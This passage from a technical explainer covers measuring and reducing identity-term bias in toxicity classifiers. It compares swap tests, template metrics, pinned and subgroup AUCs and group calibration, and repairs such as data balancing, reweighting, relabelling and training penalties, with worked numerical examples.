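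These results assume that the noise is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and found that, for a normally distributed goal and noise, dependence between the two doesn't change the "benign" outcome, in which the goal keeps rising. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* that of the noise and *c* their covariance. For a high cut-off *m*, the average goal of the selected candidates is then roughly

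*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Neither paper covers scrubbing, which masks the listed words in both the training data and the scored texts. Both papers treat optimisation as discarding low-scoring candidates and leaving the rest unchanged, whereas scrubbing gives every classifier the same perfect score *k*.

The formula shows how different the two situations are. If *M* is always *k*, the "noise" is *k* − *G*. Its variance is *a*, the same as the goal's, and its covariance with the goal is −*a*, so the formula becomes 0/0. The theory gives no result here because there are no high and low scores to select between. It also doesn't cover the lopsided comments that started the problem, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave biased training data and its effect on fairness to future work.

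### What separates the explanations

Error rates alone often can't show which explanation is right. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proves that situations with different causal structures can produce identical statistics for groups, labels and predictions. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers changed one possible cause. The table shows whether each explanation, on its own, predicts the result.

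| Result | Other words reveal the group | Labels are biased | Pre-training supplies the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking identity words in BERT's training data didn't help, but also masking co-occurring words did (Panda and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the labels depend on the group | Partly |
| RoBERTa classified "gay" alone as toxic after scrubbing of its fine-tuning data | No | No | Yes |
| Scrubbing the training data erased the pattern in a toxicity model without pre-training | No, unless the model was too weak | No | Yes |
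| An occupation classifier without pre-training or pronouns kept its gender gaps | Yes | No | No |
| Correcting labels helped African American English more than automatic methods did | No | Yes | No |

The labels in the occupation data are the jobs stated in the biographies, so annotators' prejudice is an unlikely cause there. Pre-training is marked only "partly" in the first row because it doesn't explain why ordinary co-occurring words would matter in real comments, though the masked words also included insults, and "gay" may have picked up its toxicity from those.

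Redundant encodings, labels and pre-training help explain why a classifier is unfair, and each accounts for cases that the others can't. Goodhart's law has no column because it is about why a developer might not notice the unfairness, which needs a separate test.

One such test would be to train classifiers on comments from many sites and record each classifier's swap gap. The researchers would then mask the listed words in both the training data and the scored texts, and measure the remaining group gap. If the original swap gaps didn't predict the remaining unfairness, the swap test was always an incomplete measure. If they did, masking destroyed useful information, which is a Goodhart effect even under the stricter definition. Garg, Steed and Panda and their colleagues each trained their toxicity models on Wikipedia comments alone, so their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

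The formula for omitted variables gives a reason to expect that the gaps a swap test finds before scrubbing would predict the scrubbed classifier's unfairness. Removing a listed word shifts more weight onto co-occurring words if the listed word had more weight to begin with, and the swap test measures that weight while the word is still there. A developer would therefore learn more about a scrubbed classifier's unfairness by running the swap test before scrubbing than after.

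## How can fairness be measured without relying on a word list?

A fully scrubbed toxicity classifier passes every swap test whether or not it is fair, so a developer has to check how it treats whole comments. That check takes more human labelling than a word list does, and an unfair classifier can still get a good result on any one measure.

### Template sentences

Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". They filled the templates with many identity terms to produce 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Nobody had to label the sentences one by one, and every term appeared in the same contexts.

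They summarised the results with the false positive equality difference. Let FPR be the false positive rate on all the harmless sentences and FPR*ₜ* the rate on those containing the term *t*. Then

false positive equality difference = sum of |FPR − FPR*ₜ*| over all terms *t*

Suppose four terms have equal numbers of sentences and false positive rates of 40%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The overall rate is 15%, so the terms' differences from it add up to 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50. A matching formula uses false negative rates.

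A result of zero means only that the rates are equal, so a classifier that flags 90% of harmless sentences for every term also gets zero. The sum grows with the number of terms, so results from different lists aren't comparable. The sum also depends on the threshold. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the group gap in false positives close to zero while the gap in false negatives approached its maximum of one.

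Templates also depend on a word list. If a developer masks the listed words in the texts that the classifier scores, the equality difference is zero for the same reason that the swap gap is. The false positive rate is still useful, because it would reveal a classifier that flags harmless templates for every group. But templates contain few of the other words that people use when they write about a group.

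The exact wording of the templates also affects the results. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on five of Jigsaw's templates. They then wrote 43 variations with similar meanings, such as "can be described as" in place of "is". With the variations, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. For one template, false positives seemed to vary more between groups than false negatives did under the original wording, but less under the variations. About 95% of the test sentences also came from a single template, so the totals mostly reflect how the classifier handled one kind of statement.

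Rewording can also reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to a published test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) examined geographic bias by asking two current language models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Neither model looked less biased with the published wording than with others, as it should have if its developer had trained it to pass that version. But when the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna refused to rate intelligence in 61% of cases instead of 10%. A bias score that leaves out refusals would not show that change.

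### Pinned AUC and its flaw

Websites often use toxicity scores to sort comments, so Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold. They started from AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues invented a classifier that gave high scores to all comments containing the word "short". Its AUC was 0.93 on those comments, the same as on comments containing "tall" or "average", because within each set toxic comments still tended to score higher than harmless ones. When they combined the three sets, the AUC fell to 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" outscored toxic comments from the other sets.

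Pinned AUC, a metric proposed for finding the affected group, is calculated on a test set in which half the comments are about one group and the other half are a random sample of all comments. In the invented case, it was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by much the same team, showed that pinned AUC has a serious flaw because its value depends on how many of a group's test comments are toxic. The mixed set allows four kinds of comparison between a harmless and a toxic comment, since each can come from the group or from the general sample. Pinned AUC is the average of the AUCs for these four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

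Suppose a classifier ranks every pair correctly except when it compares a harmless comment about the group with a toxic one from the general sample. It gets only 60% of those pairs right. If half of the general sample is toxic, the results are as follows.

| Toxic share of the group's comments | Share of pairs affected by the bias | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.90 |
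| 80% | 11% | 0.96 |

The classifier is equally biased in all three rows. Pinned AUC therefore tends to understate bias against groups that attract a lot of abuse, which are the groups developers have most reason to worry about.

Borkan and colleagues showed this with Perspective API. When they removed half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" from the test set, the first version's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

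Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in their audit of commercial services, but they avoided the distortion by giving each group equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts. Real comments are rarely so balanced, and even with balanced data, a low value can mean either that a classifier flags too many harmless comments or that it misses too much abuse.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

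*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaces pinned AUC with three separate AUCs. It calls comments about the group the "subgroup" and all others the "background", and it calls toxic comments "positive" and harmless ones "negative".

- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments about the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about other things. A low value points to false positives.
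- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about other things. A low value points to missed abuse.

Bikkanur and Zorian used the second and third of these when they left comments about identity groups out of BERT's training data. A small set of invented scores shows how the three differ.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
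| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.65 |

Within the group, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about something else. The harmless comment scores lower in only three of the six pairs, so BPSN AUC is 0.50. No single threshold works for this classifier. At 0.45 it flags two of the three harmless comments about the group, and at 0.75 it misses both of the toxic comments about something else.

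Each AUC uses only one kind of pair, so the share of toxic comments in a group doesn't distort it. But all three measure only how often toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. A classifier can score harmless comments about a group higher than other harmless comments without changing any of the three, as long as the toxic comments still score higher.

Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is the chance that a harmless comment about the group scores higher than another harmless comment, minus one half. On template sentences with "black", the BPSN AUCs of Perspective API's first and sixth versions looked nearly perfect, at 0.99 and 1.00. But the average equality gaps were 0.26 and 0.32, meaning that harmless sentences with "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences 76% and 82% of the time. The gap matters to sites that sort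 comments by score.

Real comments revealed more bias than templates did. Comments about Black people were among those Perspective API most often scored too high, although templates containing "black" had seemed almost unbiased. The two versions also differed less across real comments of all lengths than on short real comments alone, and templates are short.

These AUCs later became targets. According to Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference, more than 3,000 teams entered a contest to reduce bias in toxicity classifiers, and the scoring combined overall AUC with an average of the three group AUCs. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses the same kind of average to test compressed language models. For *N* groups with values *m*₁ to *m*_N, it is

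average = [(*m*₁⁻⁵ + … + *m*_N⁻⁵) / *N*]^(−1/5)

The negative power gives low values more influence. For groups with values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the result is 0.72, while the ordinary average is 0.83. A team therefore can't easily make up for treating one group badly by doing very well on the others. It also can't get a perfect result just by masking words, because the test uses real comments. But the contest's formula only rewards putting scores in the right order, so a model can do well even if the scores themselves aren't sensible.

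Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen even though it missed three quarters of the hateful statements. It usually ranked hateful statements above harmless ones but scored most of the hateful ones too low to flag.

### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often comments are toxic, so that 70% of the comments scored 0.70 are toxic. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, define calibration by group as the requirement that this holds within each group:

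P(toxic | score = *r*, group = *g*) = *r*, for every score *r* and group *g*

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts comments into bins with similar scores. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for medical models, gives the version for a single group:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group's comments in the bin) × |share that are toxic − average score|

Suppose that of 100 comments about a group, 80 have an average score of 0.10, and 8 of those 80 are toxic. The other 20 have an average score of 0.90, but only 10 are toxic. The calibration error is 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. The calibration gap is this error minus the calibration error for comments that aren't about any group.

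Good calibration doesn't guarantee few false positives. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, the unscrubbed classifier gave every comment containing the group's name a score of 0.60, and 60% of those comments were toxic. The newer measures give the following results, counting ties as half in the AUC.

| | Before deleting the name | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gap | 0.56 | 0 |
| Group gap in false positives | 100 points | 79 points |
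| BPSN AUC | 0 | 0.105 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.14 |

Before the deletion, the classifier was perfectly calibrated for the group and flagged every harmless comment about it. Deleting the name reduced false positives but worsened calibration, mainly because comments about the group that lacked the telling co-occurring word now scored 0.06, although 60% of them were toxic. BPSN AUC remained very poor, so a developer who checked it would not have trusted the perfect swap gap.

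Mathematics also limits which measures a model can satisfy at once. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with only one error-rate constraint, such as equal false negative rates. Petersen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results. If groups differ in the share of their comments that are toxic, calibrated scores can't have the same distribution in every group for both harmless and toxic comments. But once a threshold turns the scores into decisions, calibration and equal error rates can sometimes coexist.

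In practice, expected calibration error is also hard to compare between groups when one is small. It tends to be higher in small samples even when the classifier is equally well calibrated, because chance differences in each bin add to the total instead of canceling out. If 129 comments were spread evenly over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a calibration error of about 0.1 from chance alone. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found apparent differences between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients that came entirely from the sizes of the two groups. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) therefore calls the measure ill-suited to comparing groups and offers a corrected version.

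### Who decides which comments are about a group?

All these measures need a way to sort comments by the groups they refer to. Searching for listed words would leave out comments that refer to a group in other words. Borkan and colleagues instead asked online workers questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and gave them a set of options. This let them include phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god".

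Human annotation replaces a list of words with a list of identities. Annotators could choose only from the options given, so a group without its own option was labelled "other" or not labelled at all. Annotation is also expensive. All 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments have toxicity labels, but only 450,000 have identity labels. Few comments mention an identity, so the team used models trained on earlier annotations to find some that were likely to. This selection may favour mentions that are easy to recognise.

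Even in a dataset of this size, many groups are mentioned in few comments. The annotators found 10,997 comments about gay or lesbian people but only 2,499 about transgender people, and a typical test set contains a small fraction of these. The labels also describe whom a comment is about, not who wrote it, so they don't help show whether a classifier penalises African American English.

A cheaper option is to use a model to predict the group. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao et al., 2022) tested this on records of criminal defendants, predicting each person's race from their last name. The measured difference between groups could be as small as 0.02 when the true difference was above 0.10. Random mistakes make differences look smaller. If 10% of the comments assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, a true gap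 of 20 percentage points will look like 16. Non-random mistakes can distort the measurement more, for example if the group-prediction model misses the same indirect comments that the toxicity classifier gets wrong.

### Better ranking and worse calibration

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) applied several of these measures to the same classifiers. The study used 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, with 160,000 for training and 20,000 for testing, and relied on the human identity labels. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

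Surana fine-tuned it in three ways. Ordinary training minimised the average penalty over all comments. Reweighting gave more influence to comments from rare combinations of group and label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) kept shifting influence towards whichever combination currently had the highest penalty.

In the table, the error gap is the share of comments about the group that the classifier got wrong, minus the share it got wrong among comments that mention no group. Errors include both false positives and false negatives at a threshold of 0.5.

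| Comments about | Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| | Error gap | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| | Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Gay or lesbian people | BPSN AUC | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| | Calibration gap | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| | Error gap | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
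| | Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

A developer who looked only at BPSN AUC would choose reweighting for both groups. But reweighting worsened the other three measures for comments about white people. For comments about gay or lesbian people, it narrowed the error gap but widened the calibration gap and gave some harmless comments extremely high scores.

These results are compatible because reweighting pushed the scores towards both extremes. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, so most of them ranked lower, which improved BPSN AUC. But a minority scored higher, and the share above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A site that automatically deleted every comment scoring above 0.99 would have deleted none of the harmless comments about white people with the ordinary classifier, and about one in 26 with the reweighted one.

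Reweighting also made the classifier worse at ranking toxic comments about white people above harmless comments that didn't mention them. BNSP AUC, which measures this, fell from 0.948 to 0.830. There were too few toxic comments about gay or lesbian people to calculate BNSP AUC for that group.

Any measure based on gaps can improve even when the model gets worse. With group DRO, the calibration gap nearly disappeared for both groups, but only because calibration had become poor everywhere. On comments that mention no group, the calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

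The groups were small, with 276 test comments about white people and 129 about gay or lesbian people. The published percentages suggest that about 183 of the comments about white people and 94 of those about gay or lesbian people were harmless. Of these harmless comments, probably seven and four, respectively, scored above 0.99 after reweighting. With four out of 94, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The changes in the error gap are just as uncertain. If the error rate on other comments stayed the same, the increase for white people and the decrease for gay or lesbian people each came from about five comments.

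Error gaps also depend on what share of a group's comments are toxic. About a third of the comments about white people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so even a program that flagged nothing would have a large error gap. In a test on images of skin lesions, Sutariya and Petersen found that accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently mostly because the disease was more common in some groups than in others. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from harmless comments.

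The larger calibration gap for white people is the strongest evidence against reweighting. Group size may have inflated the original figure of 0.077, but the later figure of 0.232 comes from the same comments. The 95% intervals, 0.064 to 0.144 and 0.182 to 0.288, don't overlap. For gay or lesbian people, the intervals overlap considerably, so it is less clear that calibration got worse.

### Choosing measures and keeping some back

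Surana's results suggest that a developer should keep some measures out of both training and the choice between versions. If the developer uses BPSN AUC to choose a version, calibration and the false positive rate can still show what that choice made worse. But if the developer keeps adjusting the classifier until those measures look good too, they are no longer independent checks, and the developer needs new comments to get one.

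Several measures are more useful than one if they have different weaknesses. The best set also depends on how a website uses the toxicity scores.

| Use of the score | What to measure for each group |
|---|---|
| Delete comments above a threshold | Share of harmless comments above that threshold |
| Sort comments for moderators | Average equality gap for harmless comments |
| Show moderators the score as a probability | Calibration, corrected for group size |
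| Send uncertain comments to people | Errors among the comments that stay automated |

Having people decide the comments a classifier is least certain about can fail one group while working well overall. When people took over the least certain 30% of comments from Surana's ordinary classifier, the error rate of its automated decisions fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But on comments about white people, at least 14% of the automated decisions were wrong no matter how many comments people took over. Many of these mistakes had confident scores, so they were never sent to a person.

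Language models used as moderators need the same variety of checks. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo also had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, so anyone choosing by calibration alone would have picked the model that missed the most harmful items. These checks are harder when a service doesn't provide the probabilities behind a model's answers. For GPT-5.4-mini, Hu could use only the model's decisions and stated confidence. Error rates on real comments are the most direct evidence available for such a model.

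Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing those error rates across groups assumes that the labels are correct and that each group's comments are equally difficult to classify. If one group's test comments include more borderline cases, its false positive rate will be higher even if the classifier does not use group identity. A swap test avoids this problem by changing only the identity word, so it is a useful addition for classifiers that still receive the listed words.

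Reading the flagged comments can settle some of these doubts. One of Surana's harmless examples reports that "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." Reweighting raised its score from 0.68 to 0.99, a clear mistake. Another calls people in Charlottesville "Nazi scum", which a reasonable annotator might have labelled toxic. Reading also shows which kinds of harmless comment are missing from a test. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) collected slurs in real use and had people mark each one as reclaimed or derogatory. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two of the three slurs at high rates, which a test set without reclaimed slurs would not have revealed.

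The number of harmless comments about each group limits how precisely a developer can measure any of this. With 100 such comments, a developer can measure a false positive rate of 10% to within about 6 percentage points, and with 1,000, to within about 2.

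## What works better than deleting the words?

Deleting identity terms doesn't correct the imbalance in the training data, so a toxicity classifier can still learn to link the same groups with toxicity from the remaining words. When Panda and colleagues also masked words that co-occur with identity terms, false positives on real comments halved, but the overall error rate rose. Most other repairs keep the words and change something else, such as the training examples, their labels or the training objective.

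### Adding harmless examples

To address the shortage of harmless examples, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the identity terms most skewed toward toxic comments. For each term, they added enough to make the toxic share of texts containing it match the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tended to be short. Finding and labelling thousands of harmless comments would have been expensive, so they took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless.

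They added 4,620 new texts, which enlarged the training set by only 3.6%. If 370 toxic comments contained "gay", as estimated earlier, the word would have to appear in about 3,850 comments in all for its toxic share to fall to 9.6%. So "gay" alone probably accounted for most of the additions.

The team trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each model ten times and tested it on template sentences. The equality differences in the table measure how unevenly errors fall across identity terms.

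| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balanced | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

For the two equality differences, only the ratios are meaningful. Each term can add at most 1 to the total, so about 50 terms can't produce a total of 74 for a single model. The totals probably cover all ten trained copies, since Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) give the same results at exactly one tenth the size in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*.

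Balancing reduced the false positive difference by 29% compared with ordinary training and by 32% compared with the control. The control shows that adding just any polite text would not have helped. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and errors on toxic sentences became slightly more even. But about 70% of the original difference remained, and the method still starts from a list of words.

### Perspective API before and after

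Jigsaw used this kind of balancing in Perspective API, its public service. Borkan and colleagues compared the API's first version with its sixth. In the table, the middle columns show BPSN AUC, the chance that a harmless sentence with the term scores lower than a toxic sentence about something else. The last two columns come from the average equality gap and show the chance that a harmless sentence with the term scores higher than another harmless sentence. For an unbiased classifier, that chance would be 50%.

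| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | Version 6 | Scores above other harmless sentences, version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 78% | 88% |

Version 6 of the service did enormously better by the first measure, and a website could now find a threshold that separated most harmless sentences about gay people from toxic ones. But by the second measure, results for "gay" hardly improved and results for "queer" got worse. A site that sorted comments by score would still have ranked nearly every harmless sentence containing "gay" as more toxic than other harmless sentences.

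On real comments, version 6 was better for most groups, but mainly on comments under 100 characters. Most of the data Jigsaw added consisted of short texts, where the imbalance was largest, and longer comments had already shown less bias. Results for Black and Asian people did not improve even on short comments, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The improvement appeared where Jigsaw had added data, but this isn't a controlled experiment because the versions may have differed in other ways.

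### Giving existing examples different weights

A developer who can't find new examples can change how much each existing one counts. Zhang and colleagues multiply the training penalty for each comment by a weight:

weight = P(label) / P(label | identity terms in the comment)

In the full Wikipedia dataset, 868 comments contain "gay", and 57.4% of them are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. A toxic comment with the word therefore gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. After weighting, the toxic share of comments with "gay" is 9.6%, the same as in the dataset overall.

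Weighting can also neutralise words that nobody has listed. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, deleting the group's name left a co-occurring word such as "mosque" with a 54% chance of toxicity. Suppose the developer keeps the name and weights the comments by it. Toxic comments about the group then count 0.17 each and harmless ones 2.25, while the weights for other comments are 2.25 and 0.94. The weighted share of toxic comments among those with the unlisted word is

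(480 × 0.167 + 4 × 2.25) / (480 × 0.167 + 4 × 2.25 + 320 × 2.25 + 86 × 0.94) ≈ 89/890 = 0.10

That is the rate for all comments, so the word no longer predicts toxicity. Weighting removes the imbalance itself instead of hiding one sign of it, as deletion does. The calculation works because, in this example, every comment about the group contains the group's name. Comments that mentioned a mosque but not Muslims would not get the corrected weights.

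Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the same Wikipedia data and the same type of network that Dixon and colleagues used. Weighting cut the false positive equality difference by 35% and the false negative equality difference by 32%, compared with 29% and 16% for added texts. AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956. On Civil Comments, with a different network, the false positive equality difference fell from 3.09 to 0.09.

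The classifier did classify the templates more accurately, which a score close to zero doesn't show by itself, because a useless model can get one too. It flagged 0.1% of the harmless templates instead of 3.5%, and missed 6.1% of the toxic ones instead of 6.8%. But templates contain few co-occurring words, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on real comments about each group. Performance fell more on a small set of 12,097 tweets labelled for sexism, where AUC dropped from 0.920 to 0.897.

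The mathematical justification for reweighting assumes that a comment's chance of being in the dataset depends only on its label and the group it mentions. The harmless comments people collected must therefore resemble the missing ones. If none of the 370 harmless comments with "gay" is about a film festival, counting each of them twice will not teach the model about film festivals. Reweighting can also distort scores. In Surana's experiment, it pushed the scores of some harmless comments above 0.99.

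### Swapped copies and a test that matches them

Some developers create the missing examples by copying comments and exchanging the groups they mention. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, did this with Civil Comments, so that versions of the same sentence mentioned Muslims, Christians or Jews, for example. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller, related ALBERT on the result and measured group gaps for gender, race and religion. In seven of the nine combinations of model and attribute, the gaps narrowed on all three measures. RoBERTa's gap in false positives for religion fell from 2.2 percentage points to 0.1, and its AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873.

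But Elsafoury and colleagues had also balanced the test comments by swapping groups. Each group's test set therefore contained the same sentences with different group names, so comparing groups was very similar to a swap test and hardly measured differences in what people write about each group. Before any repair, switching from the original test comments to the swapped ones reduced BERT's AUC gap for race from 0.048 to 0.025.

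The same kind of training can look much worse on real comments, as it did for BERT in the experiment by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues.

### Correcting the labels

Balanced data doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Annotators often mark harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) as toxic, and Zhou and colleagues got better results from correcting these labels than from any automatic method they tried.

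They assumed that a tweet in AAE should have the same label as a version with the same meaning in white-aligned English. To produce these versions, they gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and asked it to translate each tweet. They changed the label of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic in the training data because a classifier judged their translations harmless. One was a complaint about people who are bad at texting, in which "yo ass" meant "you".

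With the new labels, the difference between how often the classifier flagged tweets by Black and white authors fell from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7, so about two thirds of it remained. The classifier's F1 score on toxic tweets also fell, from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels, so part of that drop may come from cases where the classifier was right and the test label was wrong.

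Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be mistakes. A translation can remove an insult along with the dialect, and a biased classifier then labels what is left as toxic or harmless. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators instead.

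Relabelling is the right fix only when the labels are at fault. It would have done little to correct the problem with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, because their labels had passed Google's second audit.

### Penalising changes under swaps

Garg and colleagues changed the training objective but not the data or labels. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, is the swap penalty from the earlier discussion of Goodhart's law. A higher λ makes the penalty stronger.

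At full strength (λ = 5), the penalty narrowed the gap in false positives between groups no more than masking the listed words in both the training data and the scored texts did. But the model trained with the penalty gave much more sensible scores to simple sentences. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.14, compared with 0.61 from the masked model. It scored listed words on their own at 0.12 on average, while the masked model scored the marker that replaced them at 0.54.

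The strong penalty cut the swap gap by 99% for identity terms on the team's list, but by only 16% for terms left off it. A much milder penalty (λ = 0.05) cut the gap for unlisted terms by 14% and, unlike the strong penalty, didn't widen the gap in missed abuse.

A developer who chose the method with the smallest swap gap on the listed words would therefore pick masking or the strong penalty, and both made missed abuse more uneven across groups. Testing on identity words kept out of the penalty is a more reliable check, but it still tests only the identity words themselves, so it can't reveal bias that comes from words that appear alongside them.

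The penalty also affected comments where the group should matter. Garg and colleagues tried applying it only to harmless comments, so that the model could score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently. The swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the vectors for the listed words so similar that the model could no longer tell the groups apart in any comment.

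### Penalising the importance of a word

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a model to use an identity term in context without treating the term alone as evidence of hate. They first estimate how much the term contributes on its own:

importance of *w* = average of [score with *w* − score without *w*]

A language model repeatedly replaces the words near *w*, so the average covers many possible contexts. Training then adds a penalty for each listed word, equal to α times the square of its importance. A listed word can still affect the score in combination with other words, as long as its average contribution is close to zero.

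The team fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They compared the penalty with deleting 25 identity words from the training data and the scored texts. To test for false positives, they also used 12,500 New York Times articles containing those words, which they assumed were free of hate speech.

| Method | Hateful Gab posts caught | Flagged Gab posts that were hateful | News articles classified as harmless |
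|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Words deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 89.8% |
| Importance penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Importance penalty, α = 1 | 69.4% | 64.3% | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty matched deletion on the news articles without missing more hateful posts, but it caused more false alarms on Gab itself. Going by the percentages, it flagged roughly 143 of the 1,214 harmless test posts there, compared with 107 for ordinary training. The milder penalty didn't increase false alarms there, but it improved results on the news articles less than half as much.

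The penalty also changed which words the model relied on. In a ranking of words by importance, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose into the top twenty. These two words fit Kennedy and colleagues' explanation that the model had learned to detect dehumanising language. But "stayed" also entered the top twenty, rising 5,606 places, and it is no better a reason than "muslim" to call a post hateful. The penalty applies only to listed words, so the model can still learn other spurious associations in their place.

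Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, object to making a model rely less on identity terms, because the terms can be essential for recognising abuse. They instead give BERT two extra inputs, whether a comment contains an identity term and how subjective the comment is, which an automatic tool called TextBlob rates from 0 (objective) to 1 (subjective). Ordinary BERT wrongly flagged "Men and women are segregated in mosques", which TextBlob rates 0. Across four datasets, the new model improved F1 by up to 2.4% over BERT and up to 1.9% over Kennedy and colleagues' method.

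However, subjectivity is another surface feature. A model that relies on it could miss an invented crime statistic about a minority because it sounds factual, or could wrongly flag a person's comment about being happy to be gay because it expresses a feeling.

### Removing the group from the model's vectors

A more drastic approach tries to remove information about a group from the vectors inside the model. INLP trains a simple classifier to detect the group from those vectors, subtracts the direction the classifier used, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing. LEACE, a method from 2023, achieves the same result in a single calculation and changes the vectors as little as possible.

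These methods protect only against linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. A linear classifier can't detect the group if comments about it have the same average vector as other comments. Suppose comments about a group have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and other comments have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), and a linear classifier can't separate the two sets of comments. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for every comment about the group and −1 for every other comment. The later layers of a neural network can learn to do something similar.

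Applying the removal just before the final score avoids that problem but creates another. If the raw score is a weighted sum of the vector, the average raw score must be the same for comments about the group as for other comments. In the 10,000-comment example, 60% of the comments about the group were toxic, compared with 4% of the others. A classifier with equal average scores would have to score much of the abuse about the group too low, or many other comments too high.

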